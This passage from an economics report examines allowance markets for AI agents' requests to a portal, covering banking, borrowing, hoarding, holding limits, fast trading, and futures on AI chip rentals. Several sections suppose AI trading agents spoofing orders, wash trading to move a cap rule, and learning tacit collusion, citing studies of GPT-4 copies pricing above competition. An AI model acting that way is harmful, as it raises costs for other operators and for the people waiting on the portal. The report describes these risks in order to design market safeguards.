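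| Rule | Requests on each quiet day (millions) | Requests on the busy day (millions) | Loss over three days ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No banking | 10 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Free banking | 7 | 16 | 18,000 |
| Saved allowances count half | 8 | 12 | 1,500 |
| Free banking with an hourly limit | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The hourly limit does so well partly because the figures are round, and a real limit would need a safety margin. The limit also makes places in each hour scarce. On the busy day an allowance costs $2 per thousand requests, but the last thousand requests are worth $5, so operators would compete for those places. If the agency admits whoever comes first, the fastest agents gain the extra $3. It could instead auction the places, or divide them by shares as the Hunter River scheme does. Either way, the shares or places would provide most of the server's protection, and banking would mainly let operators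 spread their costs. A large bank of allowances would also make it easier for someone to corner the market.

### Borrowers that disappear

Borrowing relieves a shortage at once, but it depends on repayment. In the trial period of the European market, firms could borrow to some extent by using the next year's allowances to cover the current year's emissions. Ferrybridge, a British coal-fired power station, was 3.6 million allowances short in 2005 and covered its emissions entirely with British allowances. In 2006 it surrendered hardly any British allowances and bought nearly all it needed abroad. Ellerman and Joskow consider this consistent with borrowing from its 2006 allocation while prices were high and buying replacements after prices fell, although the records do not rule out that it covered the 2005 shortage by buying allowances in Britain.

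A regulator can seize a power station's site and equipment if the station fails to repay borrowed allowances, but an operator of agents may have only a rented server. Suppose C borrows 3 million of tomorrow's portal allowances and closes overnight. If the agency cuts tomorrow's cap from 10 million to 7 million to make up for them, the price rises from $3 to $4.50, and A and B pay for C's default. If it leaves the cap unchanged, the two-day total is 3 million too high. With allowances for court filings, the same default would leave extra claims in the backlog until someone else filed fewer. Even when an operator repays, its borrowed requests may already have caused an outage.

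A would also have a reason to set up companies that borrow and then close. The agency could demand a deposit from every borrower and use it to buy replacement allowances if the borrower defaults. At $4 per thousand, C would deposit $12,000 for the 3 million allowances it borrowed. C would still gain from defaulting if the price rose to $5, so the deposit would have to be based on the highest likely price.

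Carbon markets limit the amount at risk in other ways. California's three-year compliance periods let firms emit early and surrender allowances later, but firms must cover 30% of their emissions every year. The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which never became law, would have let firms borrow freely from the next year's allowances but charged interest on those dated two to five years ahead. Interest discourages borrowing but does not protect against borrowers who never surrender the allowances they owe.

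Large debts also give operators a shared reason to ask for debt forgiveness. Suppose the agency lets A and B borrow throughout one month and repay in the next, and they think there is an even chance that it will cancel the debt. They will borrow until today's price is half the price they would face during repayment. That means 12 million requests a day at $2 in the first month, followed by 8 million at $4 if they have to repay. When repayment is due to begin, they owe 60 million allowances, and both can complain that the price has doubled. If the agency cancels the debt, it confirms to operators that borrowing is profitable. Operators that have banked allowances push the other way, because they lose money when the agency loosens the cap.

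In the *AI 2040* scenario, borrowing robot permits would be far more dangerous than saving them. Each year's permits would outnumber all earlier ones three to one, so a country that had saved every earlier permit could raise its production by only a third. If it borrowed next year's permits, it could build five times as many robots this year, and its rival would have no court to enforce the debt.

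## Hoarding and market power

An operator with a large bank of allowances may be preparing for a busy day or trying to raise the price. Economists have modelled hoarding to raise prices since the early 1980s and have looked for it in two American pollution markets. The figures for the portal are again calculations.

### Four reasons to hold spare allowances

Only the last two reasons in this table count as hoarding.

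| Reason | How the operator profits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | It avoids buying later at a higher price | Its holdings match its expected needs, and it later uses them |
| Speculation | It resells after the price rises for reasons outside its control | The purchase would still pay if its own trades had no effect on the price |
| Withholding | It sells fewer allowances, but at a higher price | It stops selling although its own next request is worth less to it than the price |
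| Exclusion | It wins customers from a rival | It would lose money on the allowances if the rival kept its customers |

All four can look the same from outside. A register shows that an operator's balance is growing but not why, and any large purchase raises the price, whatever the motive. The regulator can tell some of the cases apart later, because a saver eventually surrenders its allowances and a speculator sells them. But to recognise withholding, it has to know how much another request is worth to the operator, which the operator has no reason to reveal. Idle allowances are a poor clue, since the dominant operator in the example below uses every allowance it keeps.

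### A dominant seller

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1984) sets out the standard model, in which one firm knows its trades move the price, all the others take the price as given, and everybody trades once at a single price.

Suppose the portal's agency gives A all 10 million of the day's allowances, and B stands for many small operators. If A keeps *q* million, B gets the other 10 − *q* million. B's last thousand requests are then worth 6 − (10 − *q*) dollars, so the price is

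*p* = *q* − 4.

Each million that A keeps raises the price by $1. A's daily gain, in thousands of dollars, is the value of its own requests plus its income from sales:

10*q* − *q*²/2 + (*q* − 4)(10 − *q*).

A's gain is highest where its slope, 24 − 3*q*, is zero, so *q* = 8 and *p* = 4. A sells 2 million allowances at $4 a thousand, instead of the 3 million it would sell at $3 a thousand in a competitive market. Its gain rises from $54,500 to $56,000 a day, B's falls from $4,500 to $2,000, and the total value falls from $59,000 to $58,000. This $1,000 loss arises because A makes an extra million requests that are worth $2,500 to it but would have been worth $3,500 to B.

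### A dominant buyer

If A starts with *a* million allowances and the small operators have the rest, the same calculation gives

*q* = (14 + *a*)/3 and *p* = (*a* + 2)/3.

| A's free allowances (millions) | A's trade (millions) | Price ($ per thousand) | A's requests (millions) | Total value ($ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sells 2 | 4.00 | 8 | 58,000 |
| 7 | None | 3.00 | 7 | 59,000 |
| 6.25 (grandfathering) | Buys 0.5 | 2.75 | 6.75 | 58,938 |
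| 5 | Buys 1.33 | 2.33 | 6.33 | 58,556 |
| 0 | Buys 4.67 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 53,556 |

Each extra purchase raises the price of all the allowances a buyer buys, so it stops buying while another thousand requests are still worth more to it than they cost. This lowers the price. With no free allowances, A stops when the next thousand requests would be worth $5.33 to it and the price is $0.67.

Hahn (1981) showed in his thesis that a dominant firm's effect on the price depends on how much it wants to buy or sell, so size alone does not give it this power. If A receives exactly the 7 million it will use, it has nothing to gain from moving the price. Grandfathering gives A close to that amount, since past use is a rough guide to future use, and it costs only about $62 a day in lost value.

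An auction is the worst case in the table because every bidder starts with no allowances. If A is the only large bidder, it can bid for fewer allowances than it wants and bring the price down to $0.67. The agency then collects about $6,700 a day instead of $30,000.

Resale makes this harder. If allowances sell for $0.67 while A would pay $5.33 for more, traders can buy them and offer them to A, and competition among traders would push up the auction price. Banking has a similar effect. In an example from Montero (2009), *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, a large firm differs from its small competitors only in its share of a stock of saved permits. If the large firm starts with none, it lowers the initial price by only about 4%, because the other firms know it will have to buy more later, so they hold out for a better price. The total cost of cutting pollution is then 7% above the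 competitive level. If the large firm starts with the whole stock, it raises the initial price by 55% and the total cost by 28%. Where operators can save allowances, a regulator should therefore worry more about large sellers than about large buyers.

### Buying allowances to weaken a rival

Hahn's dominant firm cares only about what it pays and receives for allowances. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds that a firm may also compete for customers with the firms it trades allowances with. It may then buy more allowances, or sell fewer, to raise its rivals' costs.

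Suppose A starts with 7 million allowances, so that it has no other reason to move the price. A and B sell record searches to the same customers, and every thousand requests that B gives up brings A an extra $3 in profit. A buys a million allowances from B at $4 per thousand. It pays $4,000 for requests worth only $2,500 to it, but earns an extra $3,000 from customers who used to go to B. The total value of requests falls to $58,000, excluding A's extra profit, which comes from the customers.

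Driving B off the portal altogether would cost far more. A would have to buy all 3 million of B's allowances at $6 per thousand, or $18,000 a day, for requests worth $4,500 to A. The $9,000 A gained from B's customers would not cover the $13,500 loss. With daily allowances, A would have to repeat the purchase every day. Permanent shares are more dangerous because one purchase could keep a rival out for years.

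Exclusion can also offset the distortion that a large buyer causes. If A starts with 4 million allowances and does not compete with B, it buys only 2 million more, at $2 each. With the extra $3 per allowance from B's customers, it buys 3 million at $3 each, which is the efficient result.

Montero doubts that anyone could detect exclusion from trading records. He extended Hahn's model to a firm that dominates both the permit market and the market for its product. Such a firm also produces less to raise its product's price, so it needs fewer permits. In his example, this lower need and a weaker effect of the firm's sales on the permit price exactly cancel its motive to keep permits from rivals. Both prices are too high, yet the firm trades as many permits as it would under perfect competition, so a regulator that looked only for unusual purchases would find none.

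### An industry with a few large operators

One dominant operator is an extreme case. Suppose several equal operators take A's place, share all 10 million free allowances and each decide separately how many to sell to B. With two operators, the price is $3.60 and the lost value is $360 a day. With four, they fall to $3.33 and $111. If the four coordinated, by agreement or because their trading software learned to, the price would return to $4.

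This calculation works only if there are enough small operators to buy what the large ones sell. Montero warns that when every trader is large, theory allows many outcomes, including the competitive one.

A company's power over allowances would depend on the gap between the allowances it receives and those it uses, not on its share of the AI market. Nobody can measure that gap before a scheme exists. What the allowances cover also matters. If they covered computing power, the main holders would be the companies that run large models for customers. Exclusion of rivals would be a serious risk, because a company without computing power cannot serve anyone. Trading might also be sparse, since OpenAI would need only about 35 of the one-megawatt allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose. If allowances covered requests to one portal, the holders would include many small operators, and an operator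 that lost access could still work elsewhere. Exclusion would then mainly threaten firms that depend on that portal, such as companies that resell its records.

### What two pollution markets show

Four firms received 43% of the allowances in the American sulphur dioxide market for 1995 to 1999. Montero and Matti Liski traced these firms' emissions and allowances and found that the firms bought heavily from 2000 onwards, so they were probably not withholding allowances to sell at a high price. A large buyer trying to keep the price down should not sell at all, yet by the end of 2000 American Electric Power had sold about 1.1 million allowances and Southern Company about 1.5 million. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. Montero points out that a proper test would compare the price with each firm's marginal cost of cutting emissions.

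The evidence from RECLAIM, the Los Angeles smog market whose prices jumped in 2000, is more troubling. Kolstad and Wolak (2003) argue in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* that some power producers wanted to pay more for permits. In California's electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually set one price for the whole state. Suppose that plant emits two pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and the permit price rises by $10 a pound. Its owner can then justify bidding $20 more per megawatt-hour. Any plant the owner has outside the Los Angeles district needs no permits, so it keeps the full $20. By buying a few expensive permits, the owner could raise its income from all its plants.

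Kolstad and Wolak tested this in three ways:

- **Permit prices.** They compared 1,792 permit purchases. Producers with plants both inside and outside the district paid 21% to 27% more than other buyers for permits dated 2000, and 25% to 30% more for those dated 2001. They had paid no more than others for earlier permits.
- **Plant output.** They compared the hourly output of 92 plants with a simulation of a competitive market. Relative to the simulation, these producers' plants inside the district ran much more in 2000 than in 1998, although permits had become expensive.
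- **Bids.** They estimated from the bids what each producer's marginal cost must have been. Fuel costs raised it dollar for dollar, but permit costs raised it by less, as if the producers did not regard permits as a full cost.

Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive". The price premium finding is based on only two companies, Dynegy and Reliant. The output test is weaker than it first appears because the two companies' plants inside the district produced about 67 megawatt-hours an hour more than the comparison implied, but their plants outside it, which needed no permits, also produced about 47 more. Some plants may also have had to run because power lines could not bring in enough electricity from elsewhere, a possibility Kolstad and Wolak left for later work.

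Montero suggests that producers may instead have paid the premium because they were in a hurry to sell electricity at high prices and bargained badly. He concedes that this does not fully fit the evidence from the bids. He also asks how a producer could justify always paying more than others did to a regulator.

If Kolstad and Wolak are right, the producers had a reason to show high costs and could do so by overpaying for permits in a thin market where each pair of traders negotiated its own price. The average trade in permits dated 2000 and 2001 fell from 134,000 pounds in 1998 to 11,900 pounds in 2001. The producers were not withholding permits or shutting out rivals, and they did not need a large share of the permit market. An operator of AI agents would have a similar reason to show high costs if its contracts let it charge customers the cost of allowances plus a percentage. Kolstad and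 Wolak recommend regular anonymous trading at a single price, so that traders cannot overpay in private.

### Limits on holdings and purchases

California's carbon market has some of the most detailed rules against hoarding. The California Air Resources Board's (CARB) *Final Regulation Order* limits how many allowances a firm can hold, forbids attempts to corner the market and bars firms from holding allowances on another's behalf. The current version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026).

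In the linked markets of California and Québec, the holding limit is 10% of the first 25 million allowances in the year's combined supply plus 2.5% of the rest. For 2026, with a supply of about 303 million, the limit is 9.45 million, or 3% of the total. Firms that must surrender allowances may exceed the limit by placing the extra ones in a separate compliance account, up to an amount based on their verified emissions. This exemption does not cover traders and other voluntary participants.

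A 3% limit must exempt a firm's own needs, or A would have only 300,000 allowances for 7 million requests. But a limit with this exemption would not stop A from withholding allowances. A makes 8 million requests with the 8 million allowances it keeps, so its records would show a need for all of them. A rule that reclaimed unused allowances would not stop A either, because A uses all the allowances it keeps.

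The agency could instead set a limit with no exemption. With a limit of 7 million, A would have to sell 3 million allowances, and the market would reach the efficient result. With a limit of 5 million, the total value would fall to $55,000, $3,000 less than with no limit. Any limit below 6 million would do more harm than A's market power. To set a useful limit, the agency would need to know roughly how many requests A ought to make, which trading was supposed to reveal.

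California also limits how much one firm, or one group of related firms, may buy at each auction. The limit makes it harder to corner the market and would hinder an operator that overpays to exclude a rival. It does not stop a dominant buyer from lowering the price by buying too little.

### Common ownership

An operator could evade either kind of limit by registering ten companies and filling each one's account. California therefore makes firms under common ownership or control share a single limit. It also forbids participants to reveal their bids or bidding strategy to other firms, with a few exceptions such as related companies and declared advisers.

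Firms with different owners can still coordinate. In January 2026, CARB staff proposed that firms generally share a limit if the same person knows their market positions, or if they use the same registered commodity adviser. An adviser would be exempt if it had no power to make decisions for its clients, or if it served only firms that need allowances for their own emissions. For agents, the equivalent might be several operators that let the same software trade for them. The agency would have to know who controls the software as well as who owns the companies.

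### Reserve sales and rebates

A regulator can also weaken a dominant seller by offering allowances itself. Suppose the portal's agency promises to sell extra allowances to anyone at $3.50. A can no longer get $4, so it sells 2.5 million at just under $3.50, and the total value rises to $58,750 without the agency selling any extra allowances.

California's reserve works on this principle, with two price levels that started at $41.40 and $53.20 a ton in 2021 and rise every year by 5% plus inflation. According to CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, the state has never held a reserve sale. The market price may have stayed low for other reasons, so the lack of sales does not show whether the reserve has restrained anyone. If extra requests could crash the portal, the agency would have to set aside the reserve from within the 10 million allowances and accept that some might go unused.

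For auctions, Montero proposes rebates that remove the reason to bid low. Each bidder pays only what its allowances would have been worth to the others. Without A, the small operators on the portal would make 6 million requests worth $18,000. With A, they make 3 million worth $13,500, so A pays the $4,500 difference for its 7 million allowances. But each small operator's allowances would otherwise go to somebody who values them at about $3 per thousand, so the small operators pay nearly that much, about $9,000 in total. A public agency would find it hard to defend charging A $0.64 per thousand and its small competitors about $3.

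### The cost in thinner trading

Limits on holdings also restrict the traders who help the market function. If A bids low at the portal's auction, a single trader can thwart this strategy by buying the 2.33 million allowances that A should have bought. If each trader could hold no more than 3% of the cap, it would take eight traders to do this.

CARB's staff expect the opposite effect on supply in California, because firms near the holding limit have to sell as it falls each year. Staff estimate that these sales put an average of 14 million allowances a year into circulation. Under the supply cuts they proposed in January 2026, the limit would fall to 6.95 million allowances by 2030 and the sales would rise to 22 million a year. But the sales also leave the sellers with less room to buy when somebody else needs to sell.

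Staff were more cautious about the new rules on shared advisers. They estimated that immediate enforcement would quickly release another 23 million allowances, mostly from voluntary participants, and could make the price swing, so they proposed giving the affected firms until the end of 2029 to divide their shared limits. Agents could trade within seconds, so the portal would not need three years, but it would also have to phase in a lower limit or risk a sudden fall in the price.

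## Fast automated traders in an allowance market

An operator whose agents send millions of requests a day would probably let software buy the allowances too. A single agent might decide that a lookup is worth making, buy the allowance and send the request within a second. The evidence on fast automated trading comes from stock and futures markets, from simulations, and from planned futures on the rental price of AI chips.

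### Speed, requoting and learned strategies

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and immediately match each new order with the best offer on the list. A person might revise an offer a few times a day, but software can revise it whenever its estimate of an allowance's value changes. Suppose operators trade the portal's 10 million daily allowances in 10,000 lots of 1,000, and their agents revise the offer for each lot 1,000 times a day. The exchange then has to process 10 million messages a day, as many as the requests the portal admits, so the agency would have moved the heavy traffic from the portal to the exchange.

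Constant requoting can also make a price movement self-reinforcing. Automated traders are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes it as a warning for markets in which AI agents trade. The role of the fastest traders is less clear. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) traces the selling pressure to one large automated sell programme and finds that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

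A spike in the allowance price could let more requests onto the portal, while a crash would not, because the cap would still hold. If the agency sells extra allowances whenever the price reaches $4, a few seconds of erratic trading would release them, and nobody can recall a request once an agent has sent it. The agency should therefore base such sales on an auction price, not on the latest trade.

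Learned trading strategies can make manipulation and collusion harder to prove, because the law usually depends on what a trader intended or agreed to. An investigator can read a rule that somebody wrote, but when a strategy comes from trial and error or from a language model's training, even the operator may be unable to explain an order.

### Profits from being first

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that continuous trading lets faster traders profit even when everyone learns the news at the same moment, because an exchange that handles orders one at a time has to put someone first.

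Suppose a dealer on the portal offers to buy or sell a million allowances at close to $3 per thousand. A fault then forces the agency to cut the day's cap to 7 million, which raises the price to $4.50. The dealer tries to withdraw its offer while nine equally fast traders try to buy at the old price. It withdraws it in time one time in ten and otherwise loses about $1,500.

The dealer has to recover this loss from its ordinary customers. If such news comes every tenth day and the dealer trades 2 million allowances a day, it breaks even when it charges *s* dollars per thousand above or below the true price, where

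2,000*s* = 0.9 × 1,000 × (1.5 − *s*)/10, so *s* ≈ 0.065.

The race costs every operator that trades with the dealer about 6.5 cents per thousand. Faster machines don't reduce this cost, because if all ten traders buy them and double their speed, the dealer still loses nine races out of ten.

Budish and colleagues looked for this pattern in a future traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both follow the same American share index. As competition made traders faster, the median duration of gaps between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

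*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured the races directly, using London Stock Exchange messages that include the failed attempts ordinary trading records leave out. A typical large stock had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for over 80% of wins. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and ending them would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 17%.

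The prize was about 0.004% of turnover. At the same rate, the $30,000 of allowances that the portal issues each day would yield little more than a dollar, too little to justify building a faster machine. But the prize could be a larger share of turnover in the allowance market, because share prices usually move in very small steps, while the portal's price can jump by half when a server fails. The risk of such jumps is why the dealer's charge comes to 2% of the price. Traders would also gain a lot from being faster wherever the agency gives something valuable to whoever comes first, such as places in a busy hour.

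### High-frequency negotiation

Operators may instead bargain in private. Tomašev and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, expect "high-frequency negotiation" to become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is now. They cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants got better deals for their users. People also differ in bargaining skill, but agents can bargain far more often, so small advantages add up. Each user would want an agent that negotiates faster and with more computing power, and those who couldn't afford one would get worse deals.

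In the portal example, under an even split of the allowances, A buys 2 million from B each day for $6,000, which divides the $4,000 gain from the trade equally. If A's agent is good enough to capture 80% of that gain, A pays only $4,800, and B receives $1,200 less a day, or about $440,000 less a year.

The requests do not change, so the harm is to fairness and not to the efficiency of the cap. Waste comes in when the operators try to improve their position. Either of them would pay up to $1,200 a day for a model that shifted the bargain that far. If both buy it, the bill returns to $6,000 and they have spent the money for nothing. (Tomašev and colleagues offer a kinder interpretation, in which the extra computation goes into working out what each side wants.)

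The argument applies to private deals between two parties. If the exchange sets one price for everybody, an agent has nobody to haggle with, but it would still benefit from a better forecast of the price.

### Orders meant to mislead

A trader that places an order it plans to cancel is spoofing. Suppose agent A wants to buy a million allowances and the price is $3 per thousand. It first offers to sell 3 million at slightly above $3. Other agents infer that the price is about to fall and lower their own offers to $2.90. A buys at that price, saving $100, and cancels its fake offer. It can then place a fake buy order to raise the price and sell its allowances at $3.10.

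American law has banned spoofing in futures markets since 2010. The first person convicted under the ban, Michael Coscia, made about $1.4 million in less than three months with software that placed and cancelled large orders. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy. If a program had learned to do this by itself because it was profitable, prosecutors would have had no such request to show the jury. An allowance regulator would do better to define the offence by conduct, such as repeatedly cancelling large orders just after trading in the opposite direction.

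Agents that learn from the order book are also easy to mislead. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which some traders used the book to predict prices and others ignored it. Spoofing misled the traders who used the book but did not harm the others. Ignoring the book has a drawback as a defence, though, because the traders who used it made prices more accurate when there were no spoofers.

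In a wash trade, the same owner is both buyer and seller. The trade costs little more than the exchange's fee and creates a false record of price or volume. That record is valuable if a rule depends on it, such as the rule that raises the portal's cap by 5% when the week's average price is above $4.

With the even split, operators trade 2 million allowances a day with each other at $3. If A also trades slightly more than a million a day with itself at $6, the average price rises above $4. The agency then raises the cap to 10.5 million and divides the extra allowances equally. The real price drops to $2.75, and A gains about $1,220 a day. B gains about $220 a day, so it has no reason to complain. The people who wait longer for their records probably never learn why.

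*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong et al., 2023) estimates that wash trades made up over 70% of reported volume on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. The estimate is based on statistical irregularities in trade sizes, which the paper did not find on regulated exchanges. An AI agent can open another account as easily as a cryptocurrency trader can, so an allowance market that doesn't verify who owns each account would probably resemble the unregulated exchanges.

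### Collusion that nobody agreed to

In the previous section's example of four large sellers, the allowance price was $3.33 when each decided separately how much to sell and $4 when they coordinated. Trading software may learn to coordinate without being told to.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, made the idea prominent. They simulated two competing firms that set prices using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every round. Each program received the previous round's prices and chose its next price from 15 options. The programs had no information about each other's methods and could not communicate. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

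High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels sustain high prices.

The effect weakened with more firms, from about 85% of the possible gain with two firms to 56% with four. If the portal's four sellers also captured 56% of the gain from coordinating, the price would be about $3.56 and the value lost each day would rise from $111 to about $310.

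Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to learn to collude. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object in *Artificial Collusion* that no firm would accept such slow and costly learning in a real market. Whether the learning is too slow depends on the length of a round. With one allowance auction a day, 850,000 rounds take 2,300 years. With one every 18 seconds, they take about six months, and with a round every thousandth of a second, they take 14 minutes. Operators could also train their software in a simulated market first, although what it learned there might not work against unfamiliar rivals.

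Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. Each copy read the recent history and left notes for its next turn. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on the size of the gap. Three hundred rounds would take ten months with daily auctions, or 90 minutes with an auction every 18 seconds. But both sellers used the same model, and four operators with different models and instructions might not settle on higher prices as easily.

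Two studies come closer to a market in allowances. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, had learning programs trade a storable good, as allowances would be under banking. The programs reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to too little experimentation rather than clever punishment. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders with private information about an asset. These traders also earned more than they would have under competition, in some conditions because they had learned to punish aggressive trading, and in others because they had all learned the same mistaken caution, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity".

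The remedy depends on whether the programs are punishing rivals or making shared mistakes. An exchange can hinder punishment by hiding individual bids, because a program can punish a rival only if it can see that the rival has stopped cooperating. Hiding bids would not prevent shared mistakes, which do not depend on watching rivals. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could instead intervene while the programs learn.

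There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at stations that had nearby competitors. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

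### What automated traders add

Parts of the portal's market could not exist without software, because no person would stay up to trade a share of an 18-second period or to sell the last few thousand allowances before they expire at midnight.

Evidence from stock markets suggests that automation also makes ordinary trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing its best prices automatically, for some stocks before others. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used this staggered start in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* and found that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for large stocks. An allowance for one portal would be more like a small stock, so it may benefit less.

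Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014) that fast traders tend to push prices towards their lasting level and away from temporary errors. The traders' advantage extended only a few seconds into the future. Getting the price right three seconds sooner hardly matters to an investor who holds a share for years, but it matters more to an agent deciding whether to send a request now or in the next 18-second period.

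The European carbon market offers the best evidence on whether financial traders harm a market in allowances. After the price roughly tripled in little more than a year, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined trading records and published *Emission allowances and associated derivatives* (2022). It found no major deficiencies in how the market worked. Investment funds held only a small share of the positions. Banks mostly bought allowances and sold futures to companies that would need the allowances later, providing a service rather than betting on the price. ESMA still asked for better data and more transparency.

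ESMA's later report, *EU Carbon Markets 2024*, adds that ten participants bought about 90% of the allowances sold at auction. Most power stations and factories prefer to buy from intermediaries. These findings make a ban on financial traders hard to justify, but they concern companies that surrender allowances once a year and are weak evidence about agents that surrender them every few seconds. A search of trading records can also miss collusion that leaves no unusual trades.

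### Futures on the rental price of AI chips

The nearest real case is a set of planned American futures on computing power. CME Group (2026), which runs several large futures exchanges, announced in August that it would list two contracts on 5 October. They track the hourly rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), each contract represents 730 chip-hours, about a month's rental of one chip, and is settled in cash, not by delivery of a chip. If the rental price rises by $1 an hour, the buyer of a contract receives $730.

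The contracts did not start on time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures, extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November 2026, because it considered some issues novel or complex. Searches in early December found no report of the outcome. Two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). CME's head, Terry Duffy, has questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

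These futures differ from allowances because they put a price on computing capacity without limiting it. A high price for capacity encourages companies to build more, whereas a high allowance price doesn't create more allowances. A future also doesn't give its holder permission to do anything. Futures could still be useful alongside a cap. For example, an operator that had promised its customers a fixed fee could buy a future on the allowance price and be compensated if the price rose.

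Compute derivatives need a fair settlement price, but chip rents differ by provider, region and contract, and many deals are private. The CFTC has therefore asked whether the available data can support such a price. *CFTC seeks public feedback on compute derivatives market* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked about manipulation and about perpetual futures, which have no expiry date.

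A cash-settled contract can reward a trader for distorting a thin market. Suppose the index were the average price of 100,000 chip-hours of rentals. A trader who overpaid by $1 an hour for 10,000 of those hours would lose $10,000 and raise the index by 10 cents. If the trader also held 1,000 futures contracts of 730 chip-hours each, it would gain $73,000 on them. Kolstad and Wolak suspected something similar in Los Angeles, where power producers may have overpaid for a few permits to earn more on all their electricity.

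Allowances for requests to one portal would have an advantage over GPU hours, because the agency makes them all alike and they need no grading. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026) points out that two clusters with the same chip can differ in their connections, cooling and failure rate, so a start-up called Compute Desk is developing a system to test and grade the hardware behind each contract. The agency would also have a complete record of allowance prices if every trade had to go through its register.

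Hyperbolic's chief executive, Jasper Zhang, has proposed something closer to an allowance market. His company already manages rented chips for customers, and he would let firms resell reservations they no longer need. As with allowances, each sale would transfer a right to use something. CME's futures do not transfer that right, so a firm could be fully protected against a rise in rents and still be paying for idle machines.

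### Clearing the market at fixed intervals

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy for the speed race. The exchange collects orders for a short time, keeps them hidden, and then executes all the trades at a single price, regardless of which order arrived first.

Suppose the portal's exchange does this every ten seconds and one batch contains these orders:

| Orders to buy (thousands of allowances) | Highest price ($ per thousand) | Orders to sell (thousands of allowances) | Lowest price ($ per thousand) |
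|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.40 | 300 | 2.70 |
| 300 | 3.20 | 300 | 2.95 |
| 200 | 3.05 | 300 | 3.10 |
| 300 | 2.90 | 200 | 3.30 |

At any price below $3.10, the sellers offer at most 600,000 allowances while the buyers want at least 700,000. Above $3.10, the sellers offer at least 900,000 and the buyers want at most 700,000. The batch therefore clears at $3.10. The two highest bidders get their 700,000 allowances, the two cheapest sellers sell everything, and the seller who asked for $3.10 sells 100,000 of its 300,000. Both buyers pay $3.10, including the one who would have paid $3.40.

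Suppose instead that news of the server fault arrives four seconds into a ten-second batch. The dealer has six seconds to withdraw its old offer, which is ample time for software. Even if it fails, the nine other traders have to outbid one another for its allowances, which raises the price to about $4.50, so the dealer loses almost nothing. A trader that is a thousandth of a second faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second of the batch, which happens one time in 10,000.

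Hidden orders also make spoofing harder, because a spoofer's order must go through at least one auction, where it may be filled, before anyone can react to it. The single price removes most private haggling. Batch auctions do less to prevent collusion, because the same sellers would meet in thousands of identical auctions and could easily learn to cooperate. The exchange should therefore publish the price and the total traded, but not who offered what.

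One auction for each of the portal's 18-second periods would probably be frequent enough. A much longer interval would leave operators holding the wrong number of allowances when demand changed.

### Fees, identities and outsiders

A fee for each order can limit the number of messages. At a hundredth of a cent per order, 10 million messages a day would cost the operators $1,000, enough to discourage pointless requoting. The fee would not stop spoofing, because A could place its fake offer for 3 million allowances as a single order.

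The agency could instead charge for the size of cancelled orders. To eliminate A's $100 profit, the fee would have to exceed 3 cents per thousand allowances cancelled. But an honest dealer that replaced its offer of a million allowances in every ten-second batch would pay more than $280,000 a day, so hiding the orders is a far better defence.

If the exchange knows who owns each account, it can refuse any trade that has the same owner on both sides. This would stop A's wash trades unless A found a partner to take the other side. The register should also record which software trades for each account, since two operators that use the same model with the same instructions may act as one without communicating. Identification can't prove collusion between separate programs, but it would help investigators choose which accounts to examine.

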